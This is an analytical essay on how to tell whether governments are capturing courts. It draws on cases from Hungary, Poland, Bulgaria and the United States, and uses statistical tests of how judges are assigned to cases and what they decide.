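Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 in 2012, which opened 274 positions, mostly in higher courts. Because older judges tend to sit in the higher courts, lowering the retirement age for all judges affects those courts most. Anyone who knows the judges' ages can calculate from the bill who will have to leave and when.

The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the Hungarian law violated EU law, but only after the judges had left. When Poland lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, the European Commission brought a case at once, and the Court of Justice suspended the law before giving its final judgment. This saved some judges from early retirement and returned the Supreme Court's president to her post.

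Governments have good reasons to set or change retirement ages. The United Kingdom introduced a retirement age of 75 for judges in 1959, but only for new appointments, and the last judge with life tenure, Lord Denning, left in 1982 at the age of 83. A change that exempts sitting judges or is phased in can't create sudden vacancies. Hungary's government argued before the Court of Justice that it wanted the same retirement age throughout the public service and a better mix of ages among judges. But it was about to raise the general retirement age to 65, so the first reason didn't fit the abrupt drop to 62 for judges.

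### Rules that stop a court from deciding

A court can't decide a case if too few judges may sit or if too many have to agree. In December 2015 Poland's parliament required at least 13 of the Constitutional Tribunal's 15 judges to sit in important cases, and a two-thirds majority to strike down a law. Previously nine judges had been enough, so five votes could annul a statute, but the new rules required at least nine votes. Because of a dispute over three seats, only 12 judges could sit, so the Tribunal could not have decided such a case at all. The same law made the Tribunal hear cases in the order they arrived, which would have put challenges to the new government's laws behind the backlog.

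Any reader of the bill could have done this arithmetic before parliament voted. The quorum matters relative to the number of judges able to sit, because a high requirement can be harmless if the seats are full. Nebraska's Supreme Court needs five of its seven judges to strike down a state law, and the Czech Constitutional Court needs nine of fifteen to annul a statute. These are long-standing constitutional rules that apply whoever governs. When a simple majority raises the requirement while seats are empty and unwelcome cases are pending, it can keep the court from deciding those cases.

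### Control of the body that appoints judges

Whoever controls appointments can change a court without dismissing anybody, although it takes time. Poland's National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for judicial posts, has 25 members. Judges used to choose 15 of them, and parliament chose six. A law of December 2017 let parliament choose the 15 judges as well, so it now chose 21 of the 25 members. The lower house elected the new members in March 2018, so the change in control was visible before the new council had proposed any judges.

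Politicians choose judges in many countries with independent courts, and in several old European democracies the government appoints them directly. The Court of Justice of the European Union accordingly held that judges proposed by a judicial council aren't in doubt merely because the legislature chose most of the council's members. Graver explains that the combination of measures made the difference in Poland. The council changed hands just as the lower retirement age was about to empty seats on the Supreme Court, so the new majority could expect to fill them soon.

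Without such vacancies, a captured appointment body changes a court slowly. If 4% of a court's seats fall vacant each year, a government that controls every appointment will have filled only about a fifth of the seats after five years. An observer should therefore consider a change in the appointment body together with any measure that creates vacancies, and pay special attention to constitutional courts with short terms.

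### Disciplinary proceedings over rulings

Disciplinary proceedings also affect judges who are not charged, because they learn which decisions are risky. In Poland, judge Alina Czubieniak faced proceedings after a decision in the case of a mentally disabled defendant, and another judge faced them for wearing a T-shirt with the word "Constitution" on it to a celebration of Polish independence. Kosař and Šipulová point out that such cases went to a new disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court, filled with judges appointed under the governing party. A Polish law in force from February 2020 made questioning another judge's appointment a disciplinary offence, so judges were under threat before anyone was charged under it.

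Disciplinary files are often secret, and the first public sign of a case may be a press release from a judges' association. An observer can still ask what the judge is charged with. Taking bribes and leaving cases undecided for years are proper grounds for discipline, and Graver cites Slovakia to show how badly a country may need ways to hold judges to account. A charge based on the content of a ruling, or on applying a higher court's case law, has few innocent explanations.

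The pattern of disciplinary charges may be informative even if each charge looks reasonable. Suppose that 10 of a country's 1,000 judges ruled against the government in major cases, and that 3 of the year's 6 disciplinary proceedings are against those 10. If proceedings fell on judges at random, the chance of three or more would be about 2 in 100,000. Real proceedings aren't random, since judges in prominent cases attract more complaints, so the better comparison is with colleagues who had equally prominent cases and ruled for the government.

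The same disciplinary rule can also be safe in one country and dangerous in another. The European Court of Human Rights objected that Ukrainian judges who reviewed a disciplinary body's decisions were subject to that body. It accepted the same arrangement in Portugal because the Portuguese system didn't have the serious structural defects that Ukraine's did.

### Budgets

A budget cut can both punish a court and warn it. North Carolina's legislature halved the state chief justice's administrative budget although the state had a surplus (Versteeg). A proposed cut appears in the budget bill, usually months before it takes effect, and the court's budget is easy to compare with those of other departments.

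That comparison deals with the obvious innocent explanation, a shortage of money. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that temporary pay cuts for Portuguese judges didn't undermine their independence, partly because they applied across much of the public service as the country reduced its deficit. That reason doesn't apply to a cut that affects one court in a good year. But a government can't use a budget to obtain a particular ruling unless the judges understand what would restore the money, so an offer of money deserves as much attention as a cut. According to a 2016 newspaper headline that Versteeg cites, Arizona's judiciary would get money only if the state's Supreme Court expanded.

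### Refusing to publish or obey

Governments can also leave the court unchanged and ignore its judgments. In March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, sitting with 12 judges, struck down the law on its quorums and voting. The government refused to publish the judgment on the ground that the judges hadn't followed the procedure they were reviewing. Anyone can detect such a refusal by comparing the list of judgments on a court's website with the official gazette. If judgments normally appear in the gazette within two weeks, one still missing in the third week is a sign of refusal.

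Disobedience is harder to date when a judgment orders the government to act, because ministries can comply slowly or partly and claim to have complied fully. Sometimes they are waiting for a lawful appeal. Versteeg also separates disobedience from lawful ways of reversing a court. Canada's parliament can override some Supreme Court decisions, and many countries and American states amend their constitutions in response to rulings, but their courts are still independent. These methods change the law for the future through a procedure in the constitution, while a government that ignores a judgment follows no procedure.

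A government has little reason to disobey a court it controls, so open defiance usually means that the court is still resisting. If the defiance stops, either the government or the court may have given in. If it stops soon after the government has chosen the court's new president or gained a majority of its judges, the court has probably given in, and the improved compliance is a sign that it has lost its independence.

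### How often a loss of independence follows

Most research on these measures starts from countries where courts lost their independence, or from known attempts to pack them. Kosař and Šipulová list dozens of episodes since the Second World War, but they chose the episodes for variety and don't claim the list is complete. Such a list can show which methods captors use, but calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often governments enlarge courts, change retirement ages or reform judicial councils without any loss of independence.

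*The varying effect of court-curbing* (Aydin-Cakir 2023) examines what followed court-curbing measures in Hungary and Poland. It distinguishes formal measures, such as constitutional and legal reforms, from informal ones that lack a solid legal basis, such as a government unilaterally removing judges or threatening to. Hungary's government relied mostly on formal measures, and Poland's mostly on informal ones. The paper uses synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted mix of other countries that had a similar record before the measures began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Poland and its mix both scored 0.80 in 2014, and that a few years later the mix scores 0.78 and Poland 0.45. The estimated effect of the measures is the difference, −0.33.

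Aydin-Cakir found that the mainly informal measures in Poland eroded judicial independence much more than the mainly formal ones in Hungary. Public confidence in the judiciary fell by almost 15 percent in Poland but not significantly in Hungary (Aydin-Cakir). Her explanation is that people don't immediately question a court system that a government has rebuilt by constitutional means, and that judges who feel they have public support remain bolder.

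Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and they differed in more than their methods. Hungary's governing party could change the constitution alone and Poland's couldn't, so the Polish government had more need to break rules. An open conflict probably also affects people's judgment of a court more than a quiet one, so the gap may partly reflect how visible the measures were. Still, the result suggests that public outcry is an unreliable warning sign. Anyone waiting for broken rules and falling public confidence would have noticed Poland long before Hungary, although Hungary's government started earlier.

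### Telling reform from capture

Versteeg thinks that independence is probably at risk when a change makes it harder for a court to decide against the majority, especially if the change follows a decision that the majority opposed. Hungary's 2010 amendment fits this description. But active courts often rule against governments. If a court does so once a month on average, at random intervals, about 63% of reforms will come within a month after a government defeat by coincidence. Timing is therefore much stronger evidence when the reform concerns the same subject as the ruling, as it did with the severance tax. Timing also gives no warning when a government acts before the court has ruled against it. Graver recounts that Poland's Law and Justice party campaigned on changing the courts and moved against the Constitutional Tribunal as one of its first acts in office.

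Another clue is whether the politicians who make a change will benefit from it. Kosař and Šipulová exclude changes that take effect only when those politicians may have left office, such as the gradual near-doubling of the EU's General Court. An observer can count the seats the present government will fill before the next election and compare that with the number it would have filled without the change. The count is easy, but it can miss changes made by a government that expects to stay in power long enough to benefit later.

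Removing sitting judges is more suspicious than changing the rules for future ones, because the government already knows how sitting judges have ruled. Yet some mass removals have wide support. After reunification, Germany made all East German judges reapply for their jobs. In Albania, an anti-corruption vetting programme removed five of the nine constitutional judges, and three more resigned. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the programme when one of the dismissed judges brought a complaint.

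Knowing a government's motives would settle most cases, but governments rarely admit to bad ones. Graver therefore infers intent from the whole pattern of measures. Norway and Slovakia both reduced the number of their first-instance courts, with quite different implications for independence. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that several factors may together cast doubt on a court even if each is unobjectionable. In *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the whole sequence of Polish reforms since 2015 to conclude that they aimed to weaken judicial independence. That judgment came more than six years after the reforms began. Observers can identify such a pattern before a court does, but only after several measures, when some of the damage is done.

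The legal scholar Bojarski, whom Graver discusses, proposes a firmer criterion: an action counts as an attack on judicial independence only if it breaks domestic or international law. This works well for Poland but much less well for Hungary, where a party with a two-thirds majority could change the constitution before acting under it. A breach of domestic law also becomes hard to establish when the court that would rule on it is the one under attack.

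Kosař and Šipulová reject tests of intent and look for a justification that they can check, in four steps:

1. If packing is part of a transition to democracy, they accept it without further political conditions.
2. If it responds to widespread judicial corruption, they accept the removal of judges under reasonable suspicion, and consider respected foreign judges useful in the vetting.
3. If it responds to earlier illegitimate packing, it has to be proportionate to the harm.
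4. If its aim is a more representative or efficient court, it needs support from several parties, a constitutional referendum or backing from international experts.

In 2015, for example, Poland's outgoing government filled two seats too early, and its successor responded by filling five, which fails the third step. Arizona's expansion would fail the fourth step, because its justification was efficiency and the opposition rejected it. Hungary's government at first defended the lower retirement age as a way to remove judges from the Communist period. That argument fails the first step, because Communism had ended more than twenty years earlier, and the government later dropped it.

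In *Court-Packing* (IACL-AIDC Blog), Mark Tushnet calls this the best attempt so far to judge packing separately from the political programme it serves, but thinks it fails because the two can't be separated. In *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective* (IACL-AIDC Blog), Rosalind Dixon gives weight to the stated purpose and asks whether a government considered alternatives such as term limits or limits on jurisdiction. Measures like these can be a warning sign in one country and the milder alternative in another.

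Miljojković (2025), in *Abuse of Judicial Appointments and Dismissals*, argues that any interference with appointments or dismissals must be legal, reasoned, transparent and able to withstand public scrutiny. She lists practices that tend to fail this test, such as rushing appointments without time to examine candidates, filling vacancies created by unlawful dismissals, and changing retirement rules to dismiss judges. Reforms like Hungary's, which were legal in form, also fail it. An observer can begin to apply the test as soon as a government publishes its reasons. It is a good sign if those reasons fit the measure, stay the same and answer the objections. Hungary's reasons for lowering the retirement age did none of these things.

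The test is weakest when there are good reasons both for and against removing a judge. Miljojković pays special attention to the "inherited judge", one appointed by a former regime whom a new government wants to remove. Security of tenure protects that judge against arbitrary dismissal, but it also preserves whatever the old regime did to the court. Poland's present government can give serious reasons for replacing the people its predecessor put on the Constitutional Tribunal, but its opponents can also argue seriously that a parliamentary majority must not remove judges. Miljojković deliberately sets no fixed threshold, so two careful observers could apply her test to the same dismissal and disagree.

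A competent government can also write convincing reasons for a bad reform. Scrutiny will expose them only if someone has the time, information and freedom to examine them, and the institution best equipped to do this is often the court that the reform targets. Finally, a government that captures a court by filling ordinary vacancies may never have to give reasons. Miljojković counts appointments based on loyalty or political bargaining among the informal abuses, but these seldom leave a document that an observer could read on the day of the appointment.

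## Checking who decides which judge hears a case

A government that controls case assignment, the procedure that decides which judge or panel hears a case, may not need to change the court in any other way. Suppose a court has 40 judges, five of whom reliably side with the government, and decides 20,000 cases a year, of which 20 matter to the government. If those 20 all go to the five, the government gets the rulings it wants while the other 35 judges remain independent. No judge is removed, added or given a pay cut, so most of the signs described so far would not appear.

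Control over assignment is even more useful in courts that sit in panels. If a court drew panels of three at random from its 40 judges, any particular five judges would hold a majority on only 3.6% of panels. Someone who picks the panels by hand can give those five a majority in every case that matters.

Some countries prevent this by fixing the rule for assigning judges before anyone knows the cases. Germany's constitution forbids taking anyone away from their "lawful judge", and each year German courts adopt a plan that determines in advance which judges will hear which cases. An observer can then check a single assignment against the plan. Most of the difficulties below arise where no such plan exists or where somebody can depart from it.

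### Discretion, transfers and special chambers

The simplest way to control who hears a case is to have the court president choose the judges. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* describes an American example from the 1960s. Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Deep South, manipulated assignments so that each panel had at least two liberal judges, because he wanted the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings carried out. No government had captured his court, but a count of who heard the desegregation cases would have looked much the same if one had.

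A court president can also change a panel after appointing it. In July 2020 a Polish foundation asked how often the president of the Constitutional Tribunal had done this in each year from 2015 to 2020, and in which cases the Tribunal had replaced the reporting judge, who prepares the case and usually drafts the judgment. The request was refused. According to Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny), a lower court annulled the contested part of the refusal, and the dispute then went to appeal. An observer can count changed panels in an afternoon if the court publishes its orders, but suing for them takes years.

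A Hungarian law passed in 2011 created a National Judicial Office, whose president could transfer a case to another court if the one that would normally hear it was overloaded. Parliament chose Tünde Handó, the wife of a leading Fidesz politician, as president. In 2012 the corruption trial of Miklós Hagyó, a former Socialist deputy mayor of Budapest, was moved to a court in the town of Kecskemét. Hungary abolished the power in 2013. In *Miracle Europe Kft v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that using it to transfer a company's lawsuit had violated the right to a tribunal established by law.

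The Budapest courts were overloaded, so the transfers had a plausible justification. An observer could have tested it by comparing the transferred cases with the backlog they came from. Suppose 2% of the backlog was politically sensitive, and 3 of the first 10 transferred cases were. If somebody had picked cases without regard to subject, the chance of three or more sensitive ones would be less than 1 in 1,000. Each transfer order is dated and names the case, so this is one of the fastest checks available.

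Governments can achieve the same result by law if they give the sensitive cases to a new chamber, such as the disciplinary chamber of Poland's Supreme Court or the chamber in the crossword case, which also rules on the validity of elections. In 2014 Turkey gave decisions on arrests during criminal investigations to a small group of new judges, and challenges at first went to another judge from the same group. Statistics cannot detect this because the law sends all the cases to the chamber, so the observer has to look at the appointments, as with a new court.

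### Software with secret settings

Many courts now use software to draw the judge, which can remove the court president's discretion or merely hide it in the settings. The software usually relies on records of each judge's share of the work and who is absent, so a person who can edit those records can rig the draw without touching the random number generator. Marking 39 of 40 judges as absent for a few minutes ensures that any case drawn in that time goes to the remaining judge. Another method is to repeat the draw until a suitable name comes up, which takes eight attempts on average if five of the 40 judges are friendly.

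Bulgarian courts assigned cases with a program called LawChoice. In 2014 doubts arose about assignments at Sofia City Court, including the bankruptcy case of Corporate Commercial Bank, formerly one of the country's largest banks. Checks showed that the software could be manipulated, and in October 2015 the council that oversees Bulgaria's judges introduced a central system for all courts. Central records make it harder for staff at one court to erase a failed draw, but they give more power to whoever runs the central system.

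Poland's justice ministry built the System of Random Allocation of Cases (SLPS) and has run it centrally since January 2018. Before that, as Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* explains, courts assigned cases in the order they arrived. In criminal cases the parties could see the list of judges, and for the most serious crimes the prosecutor or the defence could ask for judges to be drawn by lot and watch the draw. Those rules left room for abuse, but a defendant could check them, whereas nobody outside the ministry could check the software.

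Watchdog Polska asked for the program's source code, but in December 2018 the administrative court in Warsaw refused. It held that the code was a technical tool with no message about public matters, and that publishing it might let outsiders interfere with the draws. Moje Państwo Foundation had more success in seeking the algorithm, a step-by-step description of what the program does. Its *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) describes four years of litigation, which ended in April 2021 when the Supreme Administrative Court held that this description was public information. The Ministry of Justice then published 46 pages. Mazur, in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, points out that the ruling did not settle whether the source code was public information too. She also cites Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which found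 that the project still hadn't achieved random and even allocation by the end of its audit. The ministry has continued to publish descriptions, and its *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025) covers the version in use since June 2025.

A description of the algorithm doesn't show that the ministry's computer follows it. Jan Żankowski, an engineer who examined the 46 pages for Moje Państwo, also wanted to see the input figures and the source of randomness. He warned that if these weren't disclosed, somebody could alter the program or repeat a draw unnoticed. He was also disturbed that the document didn't explain who controls a slider labelled "Exclude from the draw".

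He proposed using a public number, such as the day's lottery result, as the source of randomness. A court could publish the list of eligible judges and their shares each morning, then feed the winning numbers into a published formula after the draw. Anyone could repeat the calculation, and one mismatch would prove that the court had departed from its own rule, whereas a statistical test needs many cases to detect a departure.

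Polish courts have moved some way towards disclosing the data used in the draws that assign judges. In *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026), the administrative court in Lublin (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie) considered a defendant's request for the figures behind the draw that had assigned his appeal judge, including the judge's share of cases, days of absence, workload before the draw and position in the pool. The court agreed that such figures are in principle public information, but held that he couldn't use the freedom of information law to serve his private interest in his own trial and could look at the draw report in his case file instead. By that reasoning, a researcher who requested data on thousands of draws would have a better claim than he did.

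A case can be reassigned by a fair draw after its original judge was unfairly removed. In a commercial case in Warsaw, the regional court's college, a body that helps to run the court, released a judge from cases she already had, and the SLPS software drew a replacement. The judges who now had the case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a court composed in this way was independent. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025), they considered the removal arbitrary and objected that nobody could verify the software. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* observes that a draw after an irregular removal makes the result look random.

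In March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the EU Court of Justice, proposed that EU law forbids legislation that lets a court body take cases from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons, even if the judge agrees. He would accept random allocation by software that has safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. The Court had not ruled by late November 2026. If it follows him, observers could check the reasons for each removal at once.

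Both camps now make accusations about Polish case assignments. In *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), Alapjogokért Központ, a Hungarian institute close to Fidesz, accuses the Polish government in office since 2023 of ending random allocation and manipulating panels in criminal cases. Because the institute is partisan, its accusation is a reason to examine the assignments, not evidence about them.

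### Testing whether the draw was random

Where the settings are secret, an observer can still look at the results. The test has five steps:

1. Define the sensitive cases before looking at who heard them. The definition should be mechanical, such as "every lawsuit against a ministerial decree", and the person who applies it shouldn't know the judges' names.
2. Name the supposedly favoured judges from evidence outside the sample, such as who appointed them or how they ruled in earlier years.
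3. For each case, list the judges who could have received it that day.
4. Work out the chance that each case would go to a favoured judge, and add up these chances to get the expected number.
5. Calculate how often a fair draw would produce at least the actual number.

Take the court with 40 judges, five of them favoured, and 200 sensitive cases. If every judge could have received every case, the chance for each case is 5/40, or 0.125, and 25 of the 200 should reach the five. Suppose that 40 did. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of k or more out of n is

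P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where p is the chance for each case and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. For n = 200, k = 40 and p = 0.125, the result is 0.0018, or about 1 in 570. (The bell-curve approximation gives 0.001.) Chance is a poor explanation for an excess that large.

With 20 sensitive cases, the five judges should receive 2.5 on average. If they receive 5, their share is twice what it should be, but about one honest court in ten would assign them at least that many by chance (probability 0.095). They would need to receive 8 of the 20 for the evidence to be as strong as 40 of 200.

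A small sample can also hide real steering. Suppose somebody is raising the five judges' share from 12.5% to 20%. A test that flags probabilities below 0.05 would miss this about four times in five with 20 cases, but would catch it nearly nine times in ten with 200. A court that receives 20 such cases a year would take ten years to reach 200. An observer who can't wait that long can pool cases from several courts that use the same software, if there is reason to think the same people are steering cases in all of them.

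The five judges are about 87 times more likely to get 40 of 200 cases if their true share is 20% than if the draw is fair. For 5 of 20 cases, this likelihood ratio is only 2.7.

Naming the favoured judges after seeing the results invalidates the test. Even with a fair draw, the five judges who get the most of the 200 cases will have about 44 between them. An observer who picked those five and compared their total with the expected 25 would wrongly find steering in almost every honest court. Choosing which cases to count after seeing the results also invalidates the test. In 2014 a coalition that had just lost a same-sex marriage case asked for a rehearing, partly on the basis of statistics about how the court had chosen its judges. Losing litigants have a strong incentive to look for steering, but they are badly placed to decide neutrally which earlier cases count.

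When judges' chances differ from case to case, a permutation test is better than the binomial formula. A computer redraws the judge for each case from those eligible that day, using each judge's proper share, and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. If the five judges receive 40 or more cases in 18 of those runs, the probability of getting such a total by chance is 0.0018. The program can also copy the court's actual procedure. Some courts deal cases from a virtual deck with an equal number of cards for each judge. A judge who has just had several cases then has fewer cards left, so the totals vary less than under the binomial formula, and an excess of 15 is even less likely to arise by chance.

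### How lawful exceptions cause false alarms

Most courts have good reasons to depart from a simple draw, and each of them can turn an honest court into a suspicious one. Three adjustments to the same 40 cases out of 200 show how much difference they make:

| Lawful exception | Corrected calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation: 40 of the cases are tax cases, which only ten judges hear, including all five | 40 × 5/10 + 160 × 5/40 = 40 expected | No excess at all |
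| Leave: on average eight of the other judges are away, and the five never are | 200 × 5/32 = 31 expected | Probability about 0.06 |
| Related cases: 15 of the 40 followed automatically from a case one of the five already had | 185 real draws, 23 expected, 25 received | Nothing unusual |

Sending related cases to one judge saves work and avoids contradictory rulings. But a lawsuit sent to a judge because of an earlier related one isn't a new draw, so the test should count draws instead of cases.

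Exceptions to the random draw can also be used to steer cases, because somebody decides that two cases are related or that a judge is too busy. Excluding them all from the sample could therefore remove the evidence. A sensible check is to compare how often the court departs from the draw in sensitive cases and in ordinary ones. If it does so in 1% of ordinary cases and 15% of sensitive ones, the court owes an explanation, even if the remaining draws are random. Judges have more reason to withdraw from sensitive cases, so these may produce more recusals, and the observer still has to read the reasons for the departures.

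### The American courts of appeals

American lawyers long assumed that the federal courts of appeals form their three-judge panels at random, and many studies of judicial behaviour rely on that assumption. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected the calendars of all twelve regional courts for five years from September 2008, covering 10,364 panels. For each court, their program redrew the panels 100,000 times, matching each judge's chance of selection to their actual share of sittings. They compared the actual number of panels with zero, one, two or three judges appointed by Republican presidents with the average of the simulations.

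The largest departure was in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The last column shows the square of the difference between the two numbers, divided by the expected number.

| Republican appointees on the panel | Actual panels | Expected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 505 | 442 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 900 | 999 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 720 | 705 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 176 | 155 | 2.8 |

The contributions add up to about 22, a total that a random process would reach less than once in 1,000 attempts. The courts for New York, Washington, D.C., and part of the Midwest also departed from randomness at Chilton and Levy's 10% level. They estimated that four or more such results out of twelve would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. The totals of all twelve courts add up to a sum that random assignment would reach or exceed with a probability of 0.006. Most of the evidence against randomness comes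 from the Ninth Circuit, since the other eleven courts together give a probability of about 0.22.

The result depends on how panels are counted. Chilton and Levy counted three judges who sat together on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday as three panels, although many courts draw such a panel only once. If every draw appeared three times in the data, a perfectly random court would fail their test more than half the time. When they dropped panels whose three judges had already sat together within the previous seven days, 6,675 remained. Only the New York court and the Ninth Circuit still stood out, and the overall probability rose to 0.36. Chilton and Levy prefer their original count because choosing to keep some panels together for longer may itself be a departure from randomness. That is a fair point about strict randomness, but it doesn't help much in detecting steering.

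*Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein, 2014) exposed a more basic problem in an earlier draft of the article. The draft ran twelve tests on each court and called a court non-random if any test gave a p-value below 0.1. If the tests were independent, a perfectly random court would have had up to a 72% chance of failing at least one, so eight or more of the twelve courts should have failed by luck. The draft found that seven failed. The published article runs one test per court.

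The pattern doesn't suggest an attempt to favour one side. The Ninth Circuit had more panels than expected with no Republican appointees, but also more with three. New York had fewer of both, so its panels were more mixed than chance would make them. Chilton and Levy attribute these departures from chance to ordinary administration, such as spacing out a judge's sittings, holidays, recusals and the wishes of semi-retired senior judges. Levy later published interviews with 35 judges and senior administrators at five of these courts. SoCal Appellate's *Are panels really random?* (2017) quotes her conclusion that strictly random selection "is a myth", and a random draw would often have been impossible in practice. Levy argues in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* that courts can have valid reasons to depart from random selection.

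These courts give a rough false alarm rate for detecting capture. Two or four of the twelve failed the test, depending on how one counts panels, and hardly anyone would call them captured. Even if every captured court failed, a failure would be only three to six times as likely in a captured court as in one that isn't captured. The test also covers only how courts form panels, so it would not detect a clerk who sent sensitive cases to panels with favorable judges.

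### The 2025 claims about Washington

In March 2025 President Trump complained that James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, had received four high-profile cases against his administration. Trump called this "statistically impossible" and demanded an investigation (The Washington Times, 2025). Boasberg explained in court that clerks assign cases using a separate electronic deck of cards for each category of case (PolitiFact, *Fact-checking misleading statements by Trump*).

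In June, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Congress, in answer to its questions, that the court had confirmed that each of the four cases was assigned by random draw, two of them from the deck for challenges to government agencies. Between 20 January and 11 June, Boasberg got 5 of the 145 applications the court received for urgent orders at or soon after the start of a case. The US government was a defendant in 112 of the 145.

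Nobody seems to have published a proper test of those counts. RedState's *By the Numbers* (2025) set out to count how the court's cases were spread among its judges. Wake Up To Politics' *The Supreme Court is Less Predictable Than You Think* argued informally that one judge out of 25 could easily receive four of at least 80 cases related to Trump. The binomial formula supports this, since a particular judge would get four or more of 80 cases about 40% of the time if all 25 had equal chances. The judge in question also received five of the 145 urgent applications, when equal chances would have given him about six.

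The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each judge is equally likely to be assigned an application. Active judges get the same number of cards, but the chief judge and senior judges may choose to take fewer. If Boasberg had taken half an average share, he would have received about three urgent applications on average, and the chance of five or more would still be about 17%.

An exact test would need the number of cards each judge had in each deck, which the court keeps secret for good reason. A lawyer who knew which cards remained could wait to file until a preferred judge was likely to come up. Publishing the decks long after the court has used them would be much less risky. Unless the court does that, the cleanest approximate test would use only political cases filed after 27 March 2025, the day of Trump's accusation, because nobody could have used those cases to single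 Boasberg out.

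## Reading what the court decides

A government takes over a court to get the rulings it wants, so an observer could look at the rulings instead of appointments and case lists. The simplest measure is the government's win rate, the share of its cases that it wins. An observer can also check whether the government ever loses a case it badly wants to win, how often judges dissent, how long sensitive cases wait, and whether the government obeys rulings against it. These measures are easy to collect where courts publish their judgments, but they can all be misleading.

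### Twenty wins in a row

Suppose a government wins 20 cases in a row before a constitutional court. If a captured court would side with the government 98% of the time and an independent court 70% of the time, the probability of such a run is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, for a captured court and 0.70²⁰, or 0.0008, for an independent one. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is about 840. In the earlier example, where 5 of 100 comparable courts were captured, the run would raise the probability of capture from 5% to 98%.

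Now suppose the government goes to court only when its case is strong, and would win 90% of the time before an independent court. The probability of 20 straight wins there is 0.90²⁰, or 0.12. The likelihood ratio falls to about 5.5, and the probability of capture rises only to 22%. The two calculations use the same 20 rulings but differ in the strength of the government's cases, which a list of winners doesn't show.

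If the government had lost one of the 20 cases, the ratio of 840 would fall to 40, because a captured court would rule against it in 2% of cases and an independent one in 30%. The ratio of 5.5 would fall to about 1, which favours neither conclusion.

The 98% is also an assumption, and it's reasonable only for cases the government cares about. If the list includes routine disputes, a captured court might side with the government 75% of the time. Twenty straight government wins would then be only four times as likely in a captured court as in an independent court that sides with the government 70% of the time.

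### Which disputes reach the court

A government can win 90% of its cases before independent judges if it settles most of the ones it would lose. Suppose it has 100 disputes and would win 70 of them in court. If its lawyers settle 22 of the other 30, 78 go to judgment and the government wins 70 of those, or about 90%.

People who think a court is captured may stop suing the government, and the effect on the government's win rate depends on who gives up. If only people with hopeless claims do, the remaining challenges are stronger and the win rate falls. If people with good claims give up, the win rate rises. The number of challenges is therefore worth recording alongside the results, since a sharp drop can be a sign of trouble even if the win rate hasn't changed.

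In 1984 the American scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the selection of disputes for trial can hide a court's leanings almost completely. Two sides who can both predict the result will usually settle, so judges mostly see close cases. If the strength of the government's legal position in each dispute is scored from 0 to 100, an independent court might rule for the government above 50 and a captured one above 30. Once lawyers know a court's threshold, they settle the disputes far from it and litigate those near it, so the government wins about half its cases before either court. This applies best to disputes about money, because governments can't easily settle a challenge to a statute.

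Cautious judges can also affect the count by dismissing a challenge on procedural grounds, which leaves the law in force without a ruling on its merits. An observer who counts only rulings on the merits will miss these victories for the government.

After a court is captured, the government itself may start bringing cases to it. Kustra-Rogatka (2023) calls Poland's Constitutional Tribunal an "inverted court" because the government increasingly used it to shape its Eurosceptic policy. In 2021, for example, the prime minister asked the Tribunal to review parts of the EU treaties, and it held that they were incompatible with the Polish constitution. Someone who treats every finding of unconstitutionality as a sign of independence would have counted this ruling in the Tribunal's favour. The list of petitioners is public and can change within months of a takeover.

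### Defeats that leaders welcome

The political scientist Keith Whittington argued in 2005 that elected leaders may welcome a court that strikes down laws, because it can overcome obstacles they can't. These include state governments, entrenched interests and divisions within the leaders' own coalition.

A court can rule against a state government and still give national leaders what they want. In the American case *Baker v. Carr* (1962), voters sued Tennessee because it hadn't redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, which left its growing cities with too few seats. The Kennedy administration's lawyers supported the voters, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state, holding that federal courts could hear such claims. Leaders can also vote for a popular law that they expect a court to annul, and then blame the judges.

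An observer should record what the government wanted from each case, as well as whether the law survived. The best evidence of this is the government's briefs, followed by its reaction to the judgment. A government that doesn't try to reverse or get around a defeat may not have minded losing.

### Judges who turn against a departing government

Judges who lack independence can also hand the government real defeats. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, studied Argentina's Supreme Court from 1976 to 1995, when new governments routinely replaced their predecessors' judges. Justices had served an average of 5.6 years since the Perón era, compared with 16.3 years in the United States. The main threat to a justice therefore came from the next government. Helmke predicted "strategic defection," in which justices rule against the present government more often once it begins to lose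 power, especially in the cases its successor cares about.

She collected 7,562 individual votes in 932 cases in which the state was a party or somebody challenged a decree of the sitting president. She then compared the last two years of each government with its earlier years:

| Government | Votes against it in earlier years | Votes against it near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Military, 1976–83 | 36% (to 1980) | 48% in 1982, 46% in 1983 |
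| Alfonsín, 1983–89 | 37% (to 1987) | 47% (1988–89) |
| Menem's first term, 1989–95 | 40% in 1993, the peak | about 25% (1994–95) |

The military and President Raúl Alfonsín were losing power in their final years. President Carlos Menem was popular and on his way to re-election, and judges voted against him less often.

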